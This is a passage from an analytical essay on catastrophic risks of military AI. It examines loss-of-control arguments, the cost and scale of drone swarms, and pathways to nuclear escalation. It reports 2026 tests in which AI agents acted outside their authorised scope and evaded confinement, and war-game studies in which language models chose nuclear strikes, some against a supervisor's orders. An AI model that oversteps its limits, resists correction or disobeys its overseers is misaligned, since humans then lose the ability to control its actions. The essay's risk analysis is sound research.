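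Some argue that AI could acquire unintended goals because developers train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the score only approximates what they want. If an army scored a system by the number of destroyed targets in its reports, the system might learn to exaggerate that number. Critics reply that bad training usually makes software unreliable rather than giving it a coherent goal of its own. Tests tend to expose an unreliable system, though one that consistently pursues the wrong goal might pass them.

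The argument that a machine with a wrong goal would seek power goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and that more resources help with most tasks. But a machine might not pursue power just because power would be useful to it. A soldier may badly want to take a hill and still stop when ordered to, because he also cares about obeying orders. An AI system might have limited goals, or it might likewise be firmly disposed to accept correction. Probably the most important disagreement in the argument is whether training can make a system reliably accept correction, including in situations unlike the training.

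Even a hostile AI planner would need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and people to load them, and it would face other armed forces with their own AI. Supporters of the argument answer that it could act faster than its opponents, or behave well until it no longer depended on people. This assumes it would be better than everyone who might oppose it put together, which is a much stronger assumption than being better than any one of them.

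A system that did escape human control might still fall far short of causing existential harm. It could destroy several cities and then run out of missiles. To kill everyone, it would have to reach people on remote islands and in mountain villages, which most weapons are not built to do. A permanent loss of human control would not require killing everyone, but the system would have to prevent every later attempt to overthrow it.

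The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the six steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives every step 90% gets 53%, while someone who gives every step 50% gets 1.6%. Neither person is obviously unreasonable about any one step, but their answers differ by a factor of more than 30. The product covers only this route to disaster. People might also use an obedient AI to start a catastrophic war, which would not require the AI to have an unintended goal.

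A civilian AI system might acquire dangerous abilities without an army's help, so the argument does not depend on military power. Military use adds the chance that a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, starts with access to weapons. Only this added risk should count as a harm of military AI. If the chance of losing control of AI would be 3% without military AI and 4% with it, military AI accounts for one percentage point.

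Some evidence on the middle steps of the argument comes from tests in 2026, in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, acted outside their authorised scope. The tests show that capable systems can take actions nobody approved and that attempts to confine them can fail. Before then, a critic could more easily have dismissed this part of the argument as pure theory.

The incidents show much less about weapons. The agents were general-purpose software with access to computers, and a module that steers a drone to its target has no comparable freedom. An agent may overstep its limits just to finish a task, without seeking lasting power, so it remains unproven that a system with a wrong goal would resist all correction. The incidents matter most for armed forces that build planning or cyber tools on the same kind of model. If the software ignored a limit in a test, they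 have a direct reason to check whether the military version does too.

### How weak knowledge affects a probability

These sources of evidence produce numbers that look as precise as those from casualty records. To show that the evidence behind the numbers differs, Blanchard and colleagues follow the risk researcher Terje Aven and grade the strength of knowledge behind a probability as strong, medium or weak. The grade depends on the data, the models, expert agreement, whether the assumptions hold, and whether anyone has looked for surprises that the analysis would miss.

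Claims about mistaken drone strikes are fairly well supported by these criteria. There are many records of strikes, and engineers know how image recognition goes wrong, although the share of deaths due to software is still uncertain. Claims about accidental nuclear war have weaker support because the evidence comes from past false alarms and simulated crises, not an actual war. Claims about loss of control have the weakest support because the data come from systems without weapons, the main assumptions are disputed, and experts' estimates are far apart.

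In the example from Blanchard and colleagues, the risk of mistaken targeting is rated one band below the risk of hacking, which is better understood. Adjusting for weak evidence can raise the targeting risk to the same band as hacking, which removes a reason for ranking it second but doesn't give a reason for ranking it first.

One reason weak evidence should raise a probability instead of lowering it is that the average of the plausible values can be higher than the middle one. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10%. Her middle guess is 1%, but the average is about 3.7%, because the high value raises the average much more than the low one reduces it. If she reports only her middle guess, she understates the risk.

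This reasoning works for a low estimate that might be far too low, but not as a general rule. The survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is a high estimate based on weak evidence. Moving it up a band would raise it to between 40% and 60%, although the sensible worry is that 21% is already too high. When the evidence for a startling number is weak, the usual response is to adjust it towards the rate in similar cases. It is more useful to report the grade for knowledge beside the probability than to use it to move the probability in a fixed direction.

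### Weighing a speculative harm against a documented one

Two simple rules for choosing between documented and speculative harms are to discount the speculative ones and to weigh every harm by expected deaths.

Discounting speculative harms can mean passing up a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a nuclear-armed state is about to install new early-warning software. For a modest sum, engineers could first test it on decades of stored sensor data, including data from old false alarms like the one Petrov faced. If the test lowered the yearly chance of an accidental war that kills 50 million people by two in a million, it would save 100 lives a year on average. Warning systems have raised false alarms before, so a benefit of this size is not far-fetched. But nobody has ever died because of such software, so an official who discounted speculative harms would spend the money on a harm with a death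 toll. Stronger evidence might come only from the war the test is meant to prevent.

Ranking by expected deaths works well in that case but goes wrong in another. Suppose the official can fund only one of two proposals. The first would restore staff who check target lists for schools and hospitals, which would save an estimated 100 lives a year, based on past records. The second is a study of whether planning software could seize control of an army. Its author estimates that the study would lower the yearly chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that equals 800 expected lives saved a year, so ranking by expected deaths favours the study by eight to one.

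If the true reduction were one in a billion, the study would save eight lives a year and the staff would clearly be the better choice. No test or record can distinguish between these two probabilities. The choice therefore depends on the author's guess, and whoever writes the next proposal has a reason to guess higher. Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because a large enough number of descendants can make up for almost any lack of evidence.

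A better approach is to work out how much a speculative measure would have to lower the risk to match the documented one, and then check for evidence that it does. To match 100 lives a year, the early-warning check would have to lower the risk by two in a million. People can use false-alarm records and test results to argue about that figure. The study would have to lower the risk by only about one in 80 million, but nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether it would. In that case, the official can't use expected deaths to rank the two proposals.

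The risk of extinction might still be large, in which case the study could be worth far more than the staff. But the 100 lives are reasonably certain, so if the official can fund only one proposal, there is good reason to choose the staff. Any money left over would be best spent on research that could change the estimate, such as testing in simulated exercises whether planning software reliably stops when ordered to. A failure would strengthen the argument about loss of control. An army needs to know about such failures anyway, because software that doesn't stop could continue an attack after the commander learns that the target is a school.

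## Whether more of the same weapons add up to a catastrophe

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of small drones hunt down activists and politicians. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) quotes the film's creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". If he is right, the death of one farmer differs from a global catastrophe only in the number of weapons used.

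### One person's decision

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which Anthony Aguirre wrote for the institute in 2020, gives the fullest version of this argument. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person choose to kill many people directly, without an army or much other support. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify, because the number of deaths they cause is roughly proportional to the number of people using them. Small autonomous weapons that attack people would qualify, because one person could release thousands of them.

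In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns, so the weapons cost very little per death. But the organisers needed well over 100,000 people to take part, and had to persuade, order or frighten them into it. Someone with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer willing people, and the weapons, unlike people, would not desert or spare anyone out of pity.

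Kallenborn also classes some armed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but for different reasons. He notes that the US government alone has used 20 definitions of the term, so rather than rely on one, he asks why people set such weapons apart. He finds that armed swarms that choose their own targets resemble these weapons in the scale of harm and in being unable to reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They differ in how they kill, because drones carry ordinary bombs. He does not count a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction if human operators control its targeting.

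Aguirre has nearly the opposite worry. He expects these weapons to become good at telling people apart, which would let a regime single out an ethnic group. They would also leave a captured city standing. Both features would make owners more willing to use the weapons. Better recognition software would therefore weaken Kallenborn's reason for the label but strengthen Aguirre's.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn writes that such swarms can pass any arbitrary threshold for mass casualties, such as one thousand or two thousand. That is plausible for thousands of deaths, but Maas and colleagues use a threshold of one million deaths for a global catastrophe.

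### From $100 to $400 million

Aguirre thinks that mass production could plausibly bring the price of one small weapon down to $100. He assumes that half of them succeed and doubles the cost to allow for delivery:

cost = deaths × 2 × unit price / success rate

One death then costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million and use up 200,000 weapons. At the same rate, one million deaths would use up two million weapons and cost $400 million, which is less than the United States spends on its armed forces in a day.

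The multiplication is easy, but it depends on all of these assumptions:

- Each weapon really does cost $100.
- Half of them kill someone, and none kills more than one person.
- The two-millionth weapon is as likely to succeed as the first, although by then people would be hiding and armies would be shooting back.
- Delivery costs as much as the weapons themselves, whether they go to one city or to several continents.
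- Development, storage, maintenance and secrecy cost nothing.
- Somebody wants to do it, and the people whose help they need go along with it.

The first two are easy to vary. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who shares Aguirre's concern, says that a small attack drone costs about $500 and that a module to guide it over the last stretch costs about $500 more. He also reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. The table applies these figures, and two lower success rates chosen only for illustration, to one million deaths.

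| Unit price | Success rate | Weapons needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 25% | 4 million | $8 billion |
| $1,000 | 5% | 20 million | $40 billion |
| $1,000 | 1% | 100 million | $200 billion |

The highest cost is 500 times the lowest. The first row is a forecast rather than a measurement. It isn't absurd, because prices may fall, as Choussat expects, and unprotected civilians are easier to hit than soldiers behind jammers and nets.

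Maas and colleagues reply that states already have cheaper ways to kill on this scale. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and between $18 million and $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If one warhead killed 100,000 people, the American bomb would cost $49 per death, not counting the aircraft, and the North Korean one between $180 and $530. Aguirre's $400 per death is more than the American figure and within the North Korean range. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so".

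The comparison leaves out start-up costs. Aguirre points out that nuclear weapons take billions of dollars to develop, and Maas and colleagues accept that swarms might be easier to obtain because they don't need closely guarded materials such as enriched uranium. Cost per death is therefore some guide to what a nuclear-armed state might prefer, but it is of very little use for predicting what a state that can't make nuclear weapons would do.

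### Two million weapons

In 2023 Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Two million weapons would be a thousand times the forecast for attack drones. Consumer drones were more plentiful, with about five million sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues conceded that a catastrophic attack might become possible if all the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons.

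The war in Ukraine has made this part of their reply out of date. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year, roughly three times as many as it had bought in 2024. Even if only half of them were delivered, the total would exceed two million. A country under bombardment and much poorer than the United States or China was ordering attack drones by the million within six years of a forecast that the whole world would buy 2,000 in ten years. Maas and colleagues had allowed for something like this, writing that a motivated state might raise production quickly if it expected to fight an equal.

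Other forecasts have been too high. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a manuscript from about 2018, used a projection that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, more than ten times the figure Maas and colleagues give for 2020. He also thought tens of billions of small military drones might be possible in the 2020s. Ukraine's planned purchase is thousands of times smaller.

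People still pilot most of these drones, as Choussat notes, so they also differ from the weapons in Aguirre's argument in the one respect that his definition depends on. An army with a million such drones and ten thousand pilots can fly only ten thousand at a time. The number of deaths still depends on how many people are doing the killing, as it does with rifles, and each pilot can refuse. Ukraine has shown that a state can build drones in large numbers, but not that one person can use that many.

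Swarms that coordinate themselves remain small. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used AI-powered swarms in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. Larger formations are mostly displays, such as a Chinese show that set a record with 3,051 drones, all following a programme written in advance.

### The $1,000 soldier

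Founders Pledge compares Aguirre's $400 with the war in Ukraine, where it says drones can "evidently" kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, and concludes that they are "almost there". It gives no calculation for the $1,000, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Choussat's. At $500 a drone, one in every two would have to kill someone. If only one in four arrives, each arrival costs $2,000, and the cost per death is higher because some of the soldiers hit will survive. The true cost could still be near $1,000 for a good unit on a good day, but the figure is too uncertain to support much.

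Even if it is correct, it would be a poor guide to what an attack on a city would cost, and could be too high or too low. Soldiers at the front expect drones and have jammers, nets and dugouts. Most people in a city at peace have none of these, so the first deaths there might well cost an attacker less.

A price per drone, however, leaves out nearly everything that makes the drone useful. Ukraine already has pilots, workshops, scouts who find the targets, and a front line a short flight from the enemy. Its army pays for these whether or not it launches one more drone. Someone planning to attack a distant city would have to create some equivalent in secret before the first launch. A front also supplies new targets every day for years, whereas everyone who survives the first hour of one enormous attack knows what is happening. We therefore can't infer how many people would die in such an attack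 from an average over thousands of separate ones.

The war also suggests that the number of civilians killed is only loosely tied to the number of drones used. Both armies flew huge numbers of small attack drones in 2025. The UN counted 580 civilian deaths from them that year, far fewer than the number of drones, mainly because both armies were mostly aiming at soldiers and equipment.

### A swarm as deadly as Nagasaki

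In a 2021 article, Kallenborn estimated that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to match the potential harm of the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The number seems to come from his Air Force study, which gives a range of 39,000 to 80,000 deaths from that bomb. The estimate assumes that every drone succeeds and kills one person. At Aguirre's success rate of 50%, the attacker would need 78,000 drones to kill 39,000 people and 160,000 to kill 80,000. Kallenborn adds that fewer drones might be enough if each could harm several people.

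Kallenborn qualifies the comparison, writing that most swarms would fall far below this level and that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons. Even if the comparison is accurate, one attack killing 39,000 people would be well short of a global catastrophe. It would take about 26 such attacks to kill one million people.

There is almost no experience to test these claims against. In his 2020 study Kallenborn found only one mass drone attack, against Russian forces in Syria in January 2018, and it was not a true swarm. He puts the number of drones at 13 in the study and ten in his article for the Modern War Institute, while Turchin says 31. Russia reported no injuries. The rebels said they had destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million, a claim Kallenborn could not confirm.

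The Nagasaki figure helps separate accidents from massacres. Kallenborn warns that even a 0.1% chance of hitting the wrong target becomes serious across thousands of drones. In a swarm of 39,000, that chance would mean about 39 mistakes. All 39,000 would kill civilians only if someone sent them to do so. Accidental deaths would also add up slowly with drones flown singly. If one flight in a hundred killed a civilian by mistake, a million such deaths would take 100 million flights, or about 22 years of purchases at the rate Ukraine planned for 2025.

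The exception is an error that every drone shares. Kallenborn notes that drones in a swarm exchange information, so one drone's mistake can spread to the rest. Turchin lists a mistaken command among the ways a drone army might attack people nobody meant to harm. An accident could then kill as many people as a massacre, but only if someone released a very large armed fleet within reach of a city with no way to recall it.

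### Defences and distance

Aguirre adds up the attacks as if the hundredth would be no harder to carry out than the first. A commenter under his post objected that people would go indoors, that warnings would spread by phone, and that if we imagine better attackers, we should imagine better defenders too. Someone defending the post replied that this was speculative and that protecting every public place would itself be a heavy burden.

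Both points are fair, and the outcome depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose an attacker launches 200,000 weapons at a time and the first attack kills 100,000 people. If the success rate halves with each attack, the death tolls are 100,000, 50,000, 25,000 and so on, and the total never reaches 200,000 however many weapons the attacker builds. If the success rate drops by only 5% each time, 14 attacks kill a million people, compared with ten if it never drops. The same factory output can therefore lead to a catastrophe or stop far short of one, and we can't tell which from the cost per unit.

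The evidence so far on defence against drones is mixed. Most drones of some types fail in Ukraine, but the front there is full of jammers. Choussat argues that jamming won't work against drones that need no radio link, and that cities are too large to cover with nets or interceptors. He may be right about cities, but the drone failures in Ukraine also show how much armies can do to stop drones once they are frightened enough to spend the money.

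Short range is another reason that more small drones don't simply add up to a global catastrophe, which, as Maas and colleagues define it, has to span several regions. But small drones can be a danger far from a front line, as Ukraine showed on 1 June 2025 when it used drones to strike far inside Russia. Ukrainian government sources said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13 at four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles away, according to *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

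But Ukraine said that the operation used 117 drones and took about 18 months to prepare. Two million weapons would be about 17,000 times as many. An attacker can't simply repeat a secret operation 17,000 times, because the first one puts border guards and port inspectors on alert. Doubling the price of each drone is a reasonable guess for the cost of freight, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of getting that many drones into several countries unnoticed.

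### Turchin's conditions

Turchin argues that drone swarms would become a catastrophic risk in their own right only under certain conditions. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, defences would have to lag behind them, and armed forces would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. Artificial general intelligence would also have to arrive late, since otherwise it would become the greater danger before anyone had built enough drones.

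Maas and colleagues cite Turchin's price limit of less than $1 a drone when they ask how cheap a catastrophic fleet would have to be, but Turchin was working out the cost of killing everyone on Earth. He rounded the population up to ten billion and took $100 billion as the most that a superpower would spend on such a weapon. That allows $10 per drone if every drone kills someone, and less if many fail. For one million deaths, the same budget would allow $25,000 per drone, even if half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost. Attack drones already cost far less than that. Price is therefore a serious obstacle to extinction by drone, but it would hardly prevent a million deaths, at least if the attacker were a rich state.

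His other conditions, which concern what armies and governments do, have not clearly been met. Armies have bought drones by the million to destroy tanks, guns and soldiers. No government is publicly known to have stockpiled drones for killing civilians in large numbers. Turchin guesses that the chance of extinction by drone swarm is about 1%. He thinks drones are much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war that other weapons had already made catastrophic.

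### Who would want such a weapon

A state can expand gradually from ten thousand drones to two million with more money, factories and time, without becoming a different kind of state. Deciding to kill a million civilians is not a matter of degree in this way. An army that strikes a farmer's truck by mistake is not partway to that decision, and neither is an army that buys its five-millionth drone to use against tanks.

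Governments that already have nuclear weapons have the least reason to want a drone swarm. Maas and colleagues note that these governments can already do as much harm or more, and Kallenborn judges swarms a poor strategic deterrent because an enemy has so many possible defences against them. Choussat agrees that great powers would gain little but thinks rogue states might gain a lot. Unlike a biological weapon, a swarm could threaten a city without the risk of an epidemic spreading back to its owner, and drones have so many ordinary uses that other countries would struggle to keep the parts from rogue states. But a threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work, and a government that has never tried its swarm against a defended city can't be very sure that it will.

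Terrorists are more likely to have the motive than the means. The commenter under Aguirre's post argued that no such group has the industrial capacity to produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons. The reply largely accepted this and said the greater danger comes from smaller states that buy or build them and from weapons that later leak from state arsenals. In *Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter, Kallenborn still calls swarms weapons of mass destruction and says they need a strong industrial base. A leak could give a terrorist group hundreds or thousands of weapons. That might be enough for the swarm case, which would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history but far short of a global catastrophe.

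The most likely way for autonomous weapons to kill a million people is probably for a government to use them against people it already controls. The government would not have to get the weapons across a border or past another country's air defences, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide showed that the intent can exist. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns of ethnic cleansing and genocide for this reason, and Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that researchers have neglected. Autonomy would matter a great deal here, because a regime might be able to kill on this scale without finding 100,000 people willing to do it.

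A genocide of this kind inside one country would still fall outside Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, which is a good reason not to treat their threshold as the point at which mass killing by drone starts to matter. Their conclusion that swarms alone are unlikely to cause a catastrophe across several regions in the near future still looks right. The world can now make enough drones, so the conclusion depends on defence, distance and the lack of anyone known to want such a catastrophe. Someone could come to want one in less time than it takes to build a factory.

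## Whether battlefield use makes great-power and nuclear war more likely

Military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe by helping to start or widen a war in which people use nuclear weapons, even if it doesn't kill a million people directly. Maas and colleagues consider this a more serious danger than direct killing. They cite American war plans from the Cold War that projected up to 600 million casualties, and an estimate that soot from 100 bombs could cut harvests enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the models behind the starvation estimate, but hardly anyone doubts that a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so the argument is about whether military AI makes one more likely.

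### A lower political cost of war

One proposed pathway begins with soldiers who don't die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces replace soldiers with autonomous weapons in dangerous roles.
2. Fewer of the attacker's own people die in a war.
3. Leaders therefore pay a lower political price for starting one.
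4. They start more wars.
5. Some of these wars escalate, including wars between major powers.

They expect rivals of similar strength to have more small clashes that could escalate. They also expect a strong state that attacks a weak one to face less opposition at home. The weaker side, unable to kill the attacker's soldiers, may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

Whether the third step holds depends on the government. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine although well over 100,000 of its soldiers have died, so saving soldiers might not change its decisions much. The step is more convincing for democracies. As Aguirre notes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries with drones.

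The fourth step is less certain, because defenders can buy the same weapons. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, and a state that expects that kind of resistance has a reason not to invade. If both sides have these weapons, the number of wars could go up or down.

There is also some evidence against the fifth step. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the 150 expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national-security professionals play out the same crisis, except that the enemy had shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. The players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make a confrontation easier to start but also easier to stop.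 However, the players had no voters to answer to and the drones were remotely piloted, so the result may not hold for elected leaders or for weapons that choose their own targets.

### Machines reacting to machines

Aguirre also describes a problem with autonomous weapons fighting each other. Officers want to know how their own weapon will behave, but an enemy can exploit anything predictable. Both sides therefore have a reason to make their weapons flexible and hard to predict. They also want them to be fast, since the side that reacts first has an advantage. Two fleets could then begin a fight that nobody ordered and finish it before anyone understood what was happening. Pausing for human approval would make both sides safer if both did it, but a side that did it alone might lose.

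Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in an important contract for five seconds, but in a battle there is no equivalent body that can halt both sides.

RAND researchers saw a version of this in a war game with human players, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Both sides had many autonomous systems, and their speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game shows that the mechanism is plausible, but a single game can't show how often it would occur.

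The path from such a clash to nuclear war is harder to explain. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and a fight between machines may kill nobody. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two governments might face thirty wrecked vessels and a serious crisis, but they would usually have hours or days to decide how to respond. They would have much less time if the machines had hit a missile submarine or an early-warning radar.

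### Too much trust in automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. An American review later noted that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software. The aircraft were friendly, so the mistakes did not start a war, but shooting down a rival's aircraft in the same way might have caused a crisis.

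Leaders might also trust software too much when they decide whether to go to war. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) considers programs that estimate the chance of victory or escalation. It argues that they can count tanks and money but not will or luck, and that "success" means something different in each war. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy deaths and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. In 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A program that worked from the size of the two armies might well have predicted the same, and its forecast might have seemed more objective than theirs.

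Renic accepts that people have a dismal record of predicting wars, and that software does not act from revenge or fear. So the relevant comparison is between a leader given a bad forecast by a general and one given a bad forecast by a program. The danger of war rises if the leader trusts the program more, but it could still fall if the program's forecasts are wrong less often. Renic's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure either effect.

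Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that time pressure may lead commanders to accept a recommendation because they can't wait for a full analysis, and leaders to approve a strike before they understand the situation. She doesn't measure this either. The best evidence from a recent war is probably the reported finding that some American staff relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike, although that mistake concerned a target and not the decision to go to war.

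### Six nuclear scenarios

Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways a war can become nuclear. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly intensifies the conflict because it expects to gain. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks or provokes two others into war. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures combine to cause a launch without a properly informed decision. They describe six scenarios in which AI could set off one or more of these kinds of escalation.

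| Scenario | How it could lead to nuclear war | Does it need AI on the battlefield? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear decisions | Software authorises a launch, or chooses targets after a launch order, without supervision | No |
| Leaders under pressure | Faster operations, or fear of an enemy's AI, leave less time to think | Often |
| Failures in supporting systems | A fault in software for power grids, intelligence or warhead transport affects nuclear command | No |
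| Distorted information | Leaders act on forged or misleading reports, perhaps planted by a third party | No |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | AI helps an intruder disrupt the system, or an attack on ordinary forces looks like an attack on nuclear ones | No |
| Loss of nuclear stability | Drones track missile submarines or wait near launchers, so a first strike seems possible | Yes, or at least AI-guided surveillance |

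The first scenario has a precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. It still included a few human operators. Maas and colleagues find little interest among states in going further, and note that armies lack enough good images of targets such as mobile launchers to train reliable software.

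In the second scenario, a general who believes that an enemy's software can plan an attack in seconds may rush his own decision, even if the software doesn't work or doesn't exist.

The nuclear stability scenario is the one most closely tied to military hardware in the field. A state that fears losing its submarines has a reason to fire its missiles before that happens. A drone sent only to watch the submarines could cause the same fear, because the state can't be sure what the drone is for.

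None of the six scenarios requires a mistaken strike or a civilian death. A crisis over such a strike could make several of them more dangerous, but they mostly involve other effects of the same technology. Maas and colleagues describe what could go wrong but give no probabilities.

### False alarms

Early-warning systems have a long record of errors. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. In November 1979, data from a training scenario reached live American warning computers and appeared to show a massive Soviet strike. The following June, a failing computer chip put false missile counts on the displays. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case he would have used to authorise a launch. A US Senate report in 1980 counted roughly 150 false alarms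 in eighteen months serious enough to need a formal assessment.

People caught all of these errors, often by checking a second sensor. But the record is only weakly reassuring, since even if the chance of accidental nuclear war were 4.5% every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going 65 years without one.

Even very accurate software can produce alarms that are nearly always false. Suppose a program never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If the chance rises to one in a thousand a day during a crisis, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but they show why officers who would rightly dismiss an alarm in a quiet week might rightly take it seriously in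 a tense one, even though about one such alarm in eleven would still be false. The most plausible way for a battlefield incident to contribute to nuclear war is therefore by making the next false alarm believable.

It is unclear whether AI would make false alarms more common. Mistaking the moon for an attack is the sort of error that learned software could repeat, because no state has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. The faults of 1979 and 1980 had other causes, and a program that compared radar with satellite data might have rejected them sooner than people did, giving leaders more time. The danger would grow if a government trusted the program so much that it removed the independent check.

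### Simulated crises with language models

Since 2024, researchers have also tested what language models, the software behind chatbots, do in invented crises. In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models made decisions for imaginary nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model in the study escalated at first, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now long out of date, but a 2025 experiment with twelve newer ones had similar results and included nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

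Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked the action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

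The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield targets, in 64% to 86% of their games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never did.

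These percentages are based on only 14 games per model, counting each model's game against itself twice, so GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war means two games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like a way to lose.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The prompts varied in which country the model was advising, and some included sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers.

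In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

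The answers were also unstable. All five agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. A staff officer who asked once might therefore get a recommendation that another run of the same model would have contradicted. This instability is better evidence of danger than any average rate of escalation, because unreliable advice is a problem whatever the right answer is.

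The design of a test can also determine much of the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them guarantees victory at no risk. The researchers used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in this game may only have recognised the winning move. The researchers also varied the language of the prompt, and according to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

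These simulations have other limits:

- They test advice from language models, so they tell us little about drones or about whether leaders start more wars when fewer soldiers die.
- A model faces no consequences, and a real leader would have advisers who could reject its recommendation. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format also left out options such as private messages or a request for more information.
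- Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same test to people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive in some respects. That game had no nuclear options.
- People escalate in games too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, the fighting ended in a nuclear exchange with about half a billion deaths, according to Paul Bracken, who took part.

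Simulations in which a model launches missiles give good reason not to treat a model's answer as reliable advice in a nuclear crisis, but they don't prove that software is more dangerous than people.

### The break-even calculation

In the Future of Life Institute's essay, Aguirre uses expected deaths to argue that replacing soldiers with machines is not worth the risk. He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million.

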